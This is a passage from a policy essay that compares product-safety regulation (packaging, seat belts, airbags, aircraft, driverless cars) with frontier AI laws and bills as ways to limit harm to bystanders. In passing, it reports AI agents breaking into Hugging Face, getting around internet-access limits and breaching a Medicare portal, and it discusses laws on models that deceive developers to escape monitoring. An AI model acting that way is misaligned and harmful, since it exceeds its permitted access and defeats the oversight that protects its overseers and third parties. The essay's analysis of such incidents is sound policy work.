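| Checkpoint | Whether anything could have stopped the agent before it cancelled | 6 |
| Validation | Whether anyone, or any other system, independently checked the result | 4 |
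| Recovery | Whether someone can restore the slot and contain the leak | 2 |
| Contestation | Who must hear her complaint, and what they can do about it | 1 |

The numbers fall sharply after the trace. Developers document an agent's tools and logs well because they need to know what it did in order to fix it. Those logs may not help Rosa, who cannot see them and does not know they exist. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 documents, so many writers knew that agents affect outsiders but did not explain what those outsiders could do.

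The coding rules counted a feedback form as contestation only if the document described how a complaint led to a review. They did not count retrying a failed task as recovery, since retrying leaves the original damage in place. Twenty-eight documents mentioned some form of contestation without fully explaining it, and 38 did the same for recovery. Only three made it clear that there was no way to contest, while 31 were too vague to classify.

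The audit covers only publicly visible information, and research papers have little reason to discuss customer service. But ways to challenge what an agent or algorithm did were just as hard to find elsewhere. None of the 46 research papers clearly described any, and only one of the 17 other documents did.

Shi and DiFranzo propose that each consequential action should carry an identifier that the affected person can quote. She would see only the part of the record that concerns her, along with the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and how to get a correction. She would not need Daniel's original instruction, so he could keep it private. The organisation would need to keep the evidence long enough for her to discover the harm, though keeping everything indefinitely would create a new privacy risk. They want stronger checks before actions that cannot be undone, such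 as sending a patient's record to a stranger.

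## Limits on harm in product safety law

A person can challenge what an agent did only after it has harmed her and she has noticed. Product safety law instead requires regulators and manufacturers to act before anyone is injured, to protect people who may never know they were at risk. The United States has regulated cars and medicine packaging this way for over half a century, with mixed results.

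### The parts of a harm limit

A working harm limit has five parts: a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable risk, a way to measure a product against it, a duty on someone to stay within it, a power to stop products that exceed it, and a penalty. The US rule on medicine packaging has all five. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) guide *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005) explains that most oral prescription drugs need packaging that is hard for children to open but not for adults.

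To check that a package is child-resistant, testers hand it, closed, to children aged 42 to 51 months. It passes if at least 85% of them fail to open it within five minutes, and at least 80% still fail after a demonstration and five more minutes. In a separate test, 90% of a panel of adults aged 50 to 70 must be able to open and close it. Drug makers and pharmacists must use packaging that passes, and the government can stop the sale of drugs in packaging that fails. In 2018 the drug maker Dr. Reddy's paid $5 million to settle allegations that it had sold drugs in blister packs that were not child-resistant.

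A package can pass the child-resistance test even if one child in five opens it, so the test allows some risk. A stricter test would stop more children from opening packages, but also more elderly patients.

### Standards, approval, recalls and bans

A design standard prescribes how to build a product, as when US regulators required seat belts in every new car. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the manufacturer. The blade of a walk-behind lawnmower, for example, must stop within three seconds after the operator lets go of the handle. Inspectors can easily check compliance with a design standard, but it may lock in old technology. A performance standard allows better designs, but manufacturers will design products to pass the test. The US airbag test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, so manufacturers fitted airbags powerful enough to stop it. By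 2008, airbags had killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. Regulators also credit airbags with saving about 50,000 lives by 2017.

New drugs and aircraft need approval before sale, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A recall requires the regulator or the company to discover the fault. A ban makes sense if no version of the product would be safe enough.

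The United States banned lawn darts, heavy metal-tipped darts that players threw at a ring on the grass, in 1988. Since 1970, sellers had been allowed to offer them only as a game for adults, with a warning label and outside toy shops. Even so, the CPSC estimated that hospitals treated 6,100 lawn dart injuries over eight years, mostly to children. A warning label informs the buyer but can do little to protect bystanders such as seven-year-old Michelle Snow, who was not playing when a dart thrown by another child killed her in 1987.

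### Warnings and safer design

Safety engineers usually try to remove a hazard first, then put a barrier around it, and rely on warnings only for the danger that remains. Research on child poisoning supports this order. In a controlled trial in Christchurch, New Zealand, published in 1982, families who put warning stickers on poisons had no fewer poisonings than other families.

In a 1996 study, Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, compared child deaths from prescription drugs before and after child-resistant caps became mandatory in 1974. After adjusting for changes in how many drugs people took and for the long-term decline in such deaths, he found that the caps were associated with a death rate up to 45% lower than expected without them, or about 460 fewer deaths by 1992. His employer enforced the rule, and he had no comparison group without caps.

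The United States has required child-resistant cigarette lighters since 1994. CPSC researchers compared fires started by children under five, whom the design was meant to stop, with fires started by older children. They estimated that the standard had cut the younger children's fires by 58%. The standard also protected siblings and neighbours who had never touched the lighter.

Built-in protection can still depend on how people use it. Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues, in *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, surveyed 4,496 people who had called US poison centres in 2017 because a young child had got hold of pills. In 51.5% of the cases involving only prescription drugs, someone had taken the pills out of their original packaging. People often moved them to weekly pill boxes to help them remember to take them. Grandparents' medicines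 accounted for 30.7% of the prescription cases. Child-resistant caps don't protect children once the pills are out of the bottle, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest child-resistant single-dose packs that people would open only when taking the pill.

### Seat belts and the State Farm ruling

US car safety regulators tried self-protection first. From 1967 they required manufacturers to install seat belts, but most people left them unbuckled. The Department of Transportation therefore turned to automatic restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. These were airbags and door-mounted belts that wrapped around the occupant when the door closed. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that automatic restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

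Writing for the US Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) recounts how the Department of Transportation imposed, amended, withdrew and reimposed its passive restraint requirement for cars in about 60 rulemaking notices. For a time, manufacturers could choose to fit an interlock that kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers disliked it so much that in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it or accepting it as a way to comply.

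In 1981 NHTSA dropped its requirement for automatic restraints. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and occupants could permanently detach most of those belts. NHTSA feared that many people would detach them, so the rule would bring little benefit for its cost of about $1 billion.

Insurers sued. The Supreme Court held unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags. By five votes to four, it also held that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Justice White pointed out that people must fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so inertia favours its use. Surveys had found that people with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with ordinary belts used theirs. The dissenters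 thought the agency could reasonably distrust those surveys, since the cars with automatic belts also had interlocks and their owners had chosen to buy them.

After the ruling, the government required automatic restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. It also offered to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts, which gave car makers a reason to lobby for those laws. Maheshri and Winston (2026) report in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that belt use rose from 19% in 1985 to about 68% in 1995 and 92% in 2023.

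Almost everyone can come to use a self-protection device, but with seatbelts this took decades and a legal duty to wear them. How the law was enforced also mattered. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, compared US states from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Laws that required another offence first had weaker effects.

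### Peltzman, Viscusi and offsetting behaviour

A safer product may make its user less careful. This matters especially for bystanders, because a driver who feels protected and speeds up endangers pedestrians, who have no belt or airbag. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety devices required in US cars had this effect. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, but Peltzman found no reduction in national death trends. The rules seemed to have saved some car occupants while causing more pedestrian deaths. He told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that he got the idea when his research assistant looked for the benefit of the rules and couldn't find it.

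Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed Peltzman's method and cited other researchers who had found large reductions in deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used trends over time and found some offsetting, but the direct benefits of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but racing drivers gain much more from taking risks than commuters do.

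State seat belt laws allow a better test of offsetting because they took effect at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for it, and Anderson and colleagues mostly agree. But when they gave larger states more weight, a switch from weak to strong enforcement was associated with more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the vehicle in three of four estimates. This is strong evidence against Peltzman's claim that offsetting cancels the whole benefit, but it does not rule out a smaller harm to bystanders.

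Researchers also dispute the size of the benefit. Maheshri and Winston note that studies of crashes find that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states find about 10%. They argue that crash studies exaggerate the effect because careful drivers are more likely to wear belts and because crash records omit trips without a crash. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, since a law that persuades another 20 people in 100 to wear a belt that halves their risk cuts total deaths by only about a tenth. But Cohen and Einav accounted for belt use and still found a much smaller effect than NHTSA assumed.

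In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi found that safety caps had not significantly reduced aspirin poisonings. He suggested that the caps had lulled parents into leaving bottles within reach or leaving awkward caps off. Parents also seemed to become less careful with medicines that had no such caps. He concluded that painkiller poisonings rose from 1.1 per 1,000 young children in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980, and that changes in sales could not explain 47% of the rise, or about 0.19 extra poisonings per 1,000 children a year (quoted in Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*). *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1985), a broader review, found no clear benefit from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's actions in general.

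Rodgers revisited the aspirin case in 2002 and estimated that the caps had reduced child deaths by about a third. The two economists' findings may be compatible, since Viscusi counted poisonings and Rodgers counted deaths. If a cap slows a child down so that she swallows two tablets instead of twenty before a parent arrives, it could prevent a death without preventing the poisoning.

### Delays, delegation and incomplete recalls

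Institutions that approve products before sale can also make mistakes, either by allowing a harmful product or by delaying a good one. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held back thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. But when the FDA delays a good drug, patients die whom it might have saved. They are much harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug, so the agency faces more pressure to avoid wrong approvals than to avoid delays.

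In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had gained patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that patients had lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe.

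Aircraft regulation shows what can happen when a regulator lets a company measure the safety of its own product. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later cited an internal survey of the Boeing employees who did this certification work, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

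After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency alerted pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. It had the power to ground the aircraft sooner, but did so only after the second crash, when most other countries had already grounded them.

Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020 but did not end the practice. The FAA's acting head had testified that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work itself. The manufacturer also knows its aircraft best, so a regulator will always depend on it to some extent.

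Recalls can fail because they require owners to act. The CPSC reported in 2017 that companies had corrected 65% of recalled products overall, but only 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Car recalls do better because owners register their cars, so manufacturers can write to them, but a 2011 government review still found an average repair rate of only about 65%. A recall ordered by a regulator is a harm limit, but its success often depends on self-protection by owners. An owner who ignores a recall for faulty brakes also endangers other people.

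### The suspension of Cruise

Driverless cars are the closest existing example of an autonomous product operating among bystanders. On 2 October 2023 an ordinary car hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the order that California's Department of Motor Vehicles sent to Cruise (California DMV, 2023), the taxi braked hard and stopped, but then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph. Fortune (2024) reports that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

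Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the order, the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that a law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors criticised the company's response, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators.

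On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver. The department can do this immediately when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety" (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It did not have to wait for the injured woman to sue or for a court to decide who was at fault. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. To get its permits back, the company had to satisfy the department that it had corrected the problems. Within days Cruise grounded its driverless cars nationwide (Hull and Welch, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023). It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine over its incomplete reports of the crash.

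This harm limit protected pedestrians who had done nothing to protect themselves, but only after one was severely injured. Before that, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, InsideEVs reports. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says the city had also asked another state agency to set safety requirements before letting driverless taxis expand. The DMV depended on Cruise for the decisive footage, much as Services Australia depended on OpenAI's records.

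### Injuries to people outside driverless cars

Most of the evidence on injuries comes from Waymo, the largest American operator. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports the company's latest figures, from September 2026. Over 271 million driverless miles, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and the difference was greater for pedestrians and cyclists. The company describes this as an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

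Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, and they depend on the human drivers it chooses for comparison. Insurance data that Waymo analysed with the insurer Swiss Re are consistent with them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the federal government. It has no mileage data, so it compares only the types of crash, but its results are also consistent with Waymo's. None of this evidence settles whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would be expected to produce only about three.

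The number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that reported incidents involving driverless cars in the United States fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But the cars drove about 3.3 times as far, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. If those trips replaced more dangerous human driving, people outside the cars may still have been safer overall.

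A good average safety record does not rule out specific faults. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, notes that software updates have not always fixed a problem. School officials in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after a November 2025 update meant to prevent it. The children getting off those buses could do little to protect themselves.

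### What carries over to AI agents

The case for built-in protection applies well to AI agents, because bystanders like Rosa would not have to do anything to be protected. As with medicine bottles, though, users might undo the protection, for instance by giving the agent a login with wider access. They might also check an approved agent's work less carefully, and the mistakes they miss could harm other people.

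Recalls could work better for agents than for most products, because a deployer that runs an agent on its own servers doesn't have to wait for owners to act. Agents on private computers, like the one that wrote about Shambaugh, are an exception. The Waymo updates suggest that a regulator should check whether a fix works before closing the case.

Regulators would find it at least as hard to avoid delegating safety assessments to AI developers as to aircraft manufacturers, and AI developers can change their models much faster than Boeing can change an aeroplane. An approval based on last month's tests may be little evidence that an agent is safe if it has since received a new model or new tools.

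The biggest difference is that harm from agents is harder to measure than harm from car crashes. Crashes are usually easy to recognise, the United States requires companies to report those involving automated driving, and researchers can compare crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers. There is no agreed way to combine agent harms such as cancelled appointments, leaked records and false accusations into one measure, and many victims never learn that an agent was involved.

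AI agents also have no agreed unit of activity equivalent to the mile. Suppose a booking agent completes a million tasks of five steps each and wrongly cancels 100 patients' appointments, or one per 50,000 steps. If the developer splits every task into 50 smaller steps, the rate falls to one per 500,000, although the same number of patients lose their appointments. Counting by task would avoid that problem, but one task may involve a single booking and another thousands.

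Regulators could start with harms that are easier to count. For example, a clinic's booking system could record how many appointments agents changed and how many of those changes the patient had not authorised. Receptionists make the same kind of mistake, so their error rate would provide a baseline. No similar baseline exists for an agent that breaks into another company's servers during a test. Laws on frontier AI have mostly relied on other thresholds, such as the computing power used to train a model.

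## Limits on harm in frontier AI law

Laws on frontier AI apply to models based on the computing power used to train them. Many also set a threshold of harm, such as 50 deaths, that determines which risks a developer must assess. Some bills would use the same threshold to determine when a government may stop a model. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor predictor of what an agent will do to other people. The harm threshold is more relevant, but it excludes most of the harm that agents have done so far.

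The European Union has a clear legal power to withdraw a frontier model from the market, which the United States lacks. American states mostly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them, the White House relies on voluntary commitments, and Congress has not passed the bills that would set stronger federal limits.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add other models with comparable abilities or reach. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them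 until 2 August 2026.

The Act sets no numerical ceiling on systemic risk. Its definition of systemic risk covers large-scale negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A serious incident can be a single death or serious harm to property. These thresholds are much lower than those in American law but vaguer, so a provider and the Commission could easily disagree about whether a risk is acceptable.

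The Act does not require approval before a model is released. The provider makes the first assessment. The Commission's AI Office can then demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Where necessary, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

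Bystanders have almost no formal role. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, and a panel of scientists can alert the office to a risk. Complaints under the general right in Article 85 go to national authorities, which mainly supervise AI systems and not the models inside them.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted its own frontier law, SB 315. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that controversy over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, helped push state legislators towards transparency and away from liability. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the three state laws as broadly similar, with duties to publish information and report incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

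SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

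A developer's framework is binding under SB 53, because California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a failure to follow it. But the developer writes the framework and decides how much risk is too much. The law therefore has two parts of a working harm limit, a duty and a penalty, but lacks a public limit on risk and a power to stop a model. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can go to court to enforce the law.

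### The White House's voluntary accord

In August 2026 the White House invited AI companies to review a new safety framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

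The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges remain voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline will not have broken any statute.

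The administration may still have more influence over releases than the accord's legal status suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company that wants federal contracts or goodwill may be reluctant to release a model over the government's objection. But this informal pressure can change with the president's priorities, and it gives bystanders no rights they can enforce.

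### Three bills in Congress

The three leading bills, none of which has become law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. According to Hashim and colleagues, none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that version as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

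The July version shows in detail how a federal harm limit could work. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the process would run as follows:

1. A developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If it also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years, it must hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator with a government licence.
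2. The evaluator, with access to unredacted records at any time, judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
3. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
4. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
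5. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same thresholds as California, 50 casualties or $1 billion, but applies a different test of what is acceptable. The evaluator judges precautions adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because this test adds everyone's gains and losses together, a model could pass because it saves its users a great deal of money, even if it poses a serious risk to bystanders who gain nothing from it.

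Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, would go further. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless the government stopped it. If nobody were sure how dangerous a model was, the MONITOR Act would require the developer to resolve the doubt before release.

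The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. Developers would be liable for some harm to third parties. The sponsors promise civil penalties and call the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The bill is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican backs it.

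| Law or proposal | Threshold | Who measures | Who can stop a model | Role for a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ operations for coverage; systemic risk, with no set number | Provider, then the AI Office or its experts | The Commission | No formal complaint about a model |
| State frontier laws (California in force; New York from January 2027; Illinois enacted) | In California, 10²⁶ operations; over 50 casualties or $1 billion | Developer | No regulator, under California's law | In California, can report an incident |
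| White House accord (voluntary) | None in law | Developer and its auditor | Nobody, except by informal pressure | None |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed; July details) | 10²⁶ operations; over 50 casualties or $1 billion | Licensed private evaluator | Secretary of Commerce | None in the enforcement process |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before release of an advanced model | Independent evaluators | The new regulator, by withholding approval | No known role |
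| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Standards that the government would set | Government evaluators | Secretary of Commerce | A liability rule for harm to third parties |

Federal law could also weaken protection if it replaced state laws with milder ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it would override so much state law. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to rules on catastrophic risk, and the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

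The July bill offered much larger penalties in exchange. IAPP puts the caps in the state laws at $1 million to $3 million, whereas the federal bill would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

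The July FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers as Anthropic's draft, so critics have concentrated on how hard it would be for the government to act on them. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an order, which the developer may then challenge, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

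The court would also have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider how leaving the model in use might hurt the public. This is a serious omission for bystanders, because the court would consider them mainly as people who might lose a useful product.

Critics also object that evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. Since the draft would also override state frontier laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

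Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other concerns. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

A court could protect a developer from a government that blocked its model for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with that risk in mind, after the executive branch had targeted the company. But the July FRONTIER Act also protects developers through time limits, written findings and a hearing. A model that poses an imminent danger could cause harm while a court considered whether the government had proved its case.

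### The 2026 incidents against a catastrophe threshold

The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack and got around limits on their internet access, which is the sort of conduct these laws list. But nobody died, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The breach of the Medicare portal was also an intrusion without close human oversight, but the Australian government found no evidence that it had affected any individuals. The post about Shambaugh falls further below the threshold, because harm to a person's reputation is neither physical injury nor property damage.

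| Incident | Listed conduct | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion | Loss of control, reportable under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | No | Probably |
| Medicare portal breach | Probably | No | Probably |
| Post about Shambaugh | Probably not | No | Unlikely, since the developer had already handed the model to others |
| Rosa's cancelled appointment (hypothetical) | No | No | No |

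These laws could still be useful when an incident causes little damage, because catastrophic risk refers to what a model might do next. A regulator could reasonably ask what the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done to a hospital network or a power company, and could treat even a minor incident as evidence of catastrophic risk. But the regulator would have to learn of the incident first, so the reporting rules matter at least as much as the threshold for stopping a model.

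These rules differ in ways that would have affected both OpenAI incidents. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the July FRONTIER Act has no such condition. SB 53 also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

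California's SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if the breach had qualified under that law, a report would have been due by about 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to a Californian emergency office, and neither SB 53 nor the July FRONTIER Act's reporting rule requires a developer to tell the organisation its agent broke into.

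The requirement that all the harm come from a single incident excludes another large group of cases. Suppose an agent wrongly takes $500 from each of 3 million people, for a total of $1.5 billion. The loss exceeds the threshold if the agent takes the money in one coordinated theft, but not if it makes 3 million separate mistakes over a year, because each incident then accounts for only $500. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June federal draft dropped the single-incident requirement, but the July bill restored it.

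Product safety law has no comparable minimum. Early airbags killed people in separate crashes, so a single-incident rule would not have covered any of those deaths. California suspended Cruise's driverless cars after one woman was severely injured, under a law that allowed suspension for any unreasonable risk to public safety. A high threshold makes more sense for an order that shuts down a model millions of people use than for a duty to report, which puts little burden on the developer and could reveal a pattern of small harms.

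### What regulators know and how fast they can act

Developers know their models better than any regulator does, which was one of Shavell's reasons for preferring liability in some cases. A regulator might ban a safe model or approve a dangerous one because it ran the wrong tests. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, answers that the FRONTIER Act does not write any single test into law. Licensed evaluators would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any evaluator whose work failed in practice. The SAFE AI Act would instead narrow the knowledge gap by placing government staff inside the companies.

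Both approaches need skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal testing requirement, observes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. It adds that, with about five frontier laboratories to assess, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from nothing. Having so few companies to assess makes the task more manageable than drug or aircraft regulation, where one agency oversees many products.

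Regulators would also need the power to correct a threshold that proved wrong. The July FRONTIER Act would let the new regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the model could fall outside the law until Congress acted. The EU's rule is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

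Another objection is that the limits would take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. The July FRONTIER Act would give the regulator 180 days to write its main rules and large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers partly answer this objection, since they would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model almost immediately.

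An official who has emergency powers but no evaluators might not know when to use those powers. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring incident reports from the first day, because a developer can report that its agent has broken into another company's systems before a safety standard is finished.

### Models, tools and permissions

A law that regulates models may not address what makes a particular agent dangerous. The same model can answer questions harmlessly in one product and cancel a patient's appointment in another, because the second product has a login to the clinic's booking system. Adding that login does not change the model's training compute, so a legal threshold based on compute would not account for it.

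The July FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem. A significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature, can count as a substantial modification if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new transparency report. The bill would also leave states free to regulate deployers and users, so a state could forbid agents from changing other people's records without a check, whatever model the agents use.

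That reply works only if somebody writes the second set of rules. The EU regulates AI systems separately from models, but a booking assistant is probably not on its high-risk list. Frontier laws are better suited to dangerous abilities that a model has in every product, such as breaking into computers. Rosa needs rules about access and permissions that bind the deployer or the clinic.

### Internal tests and the research exemption

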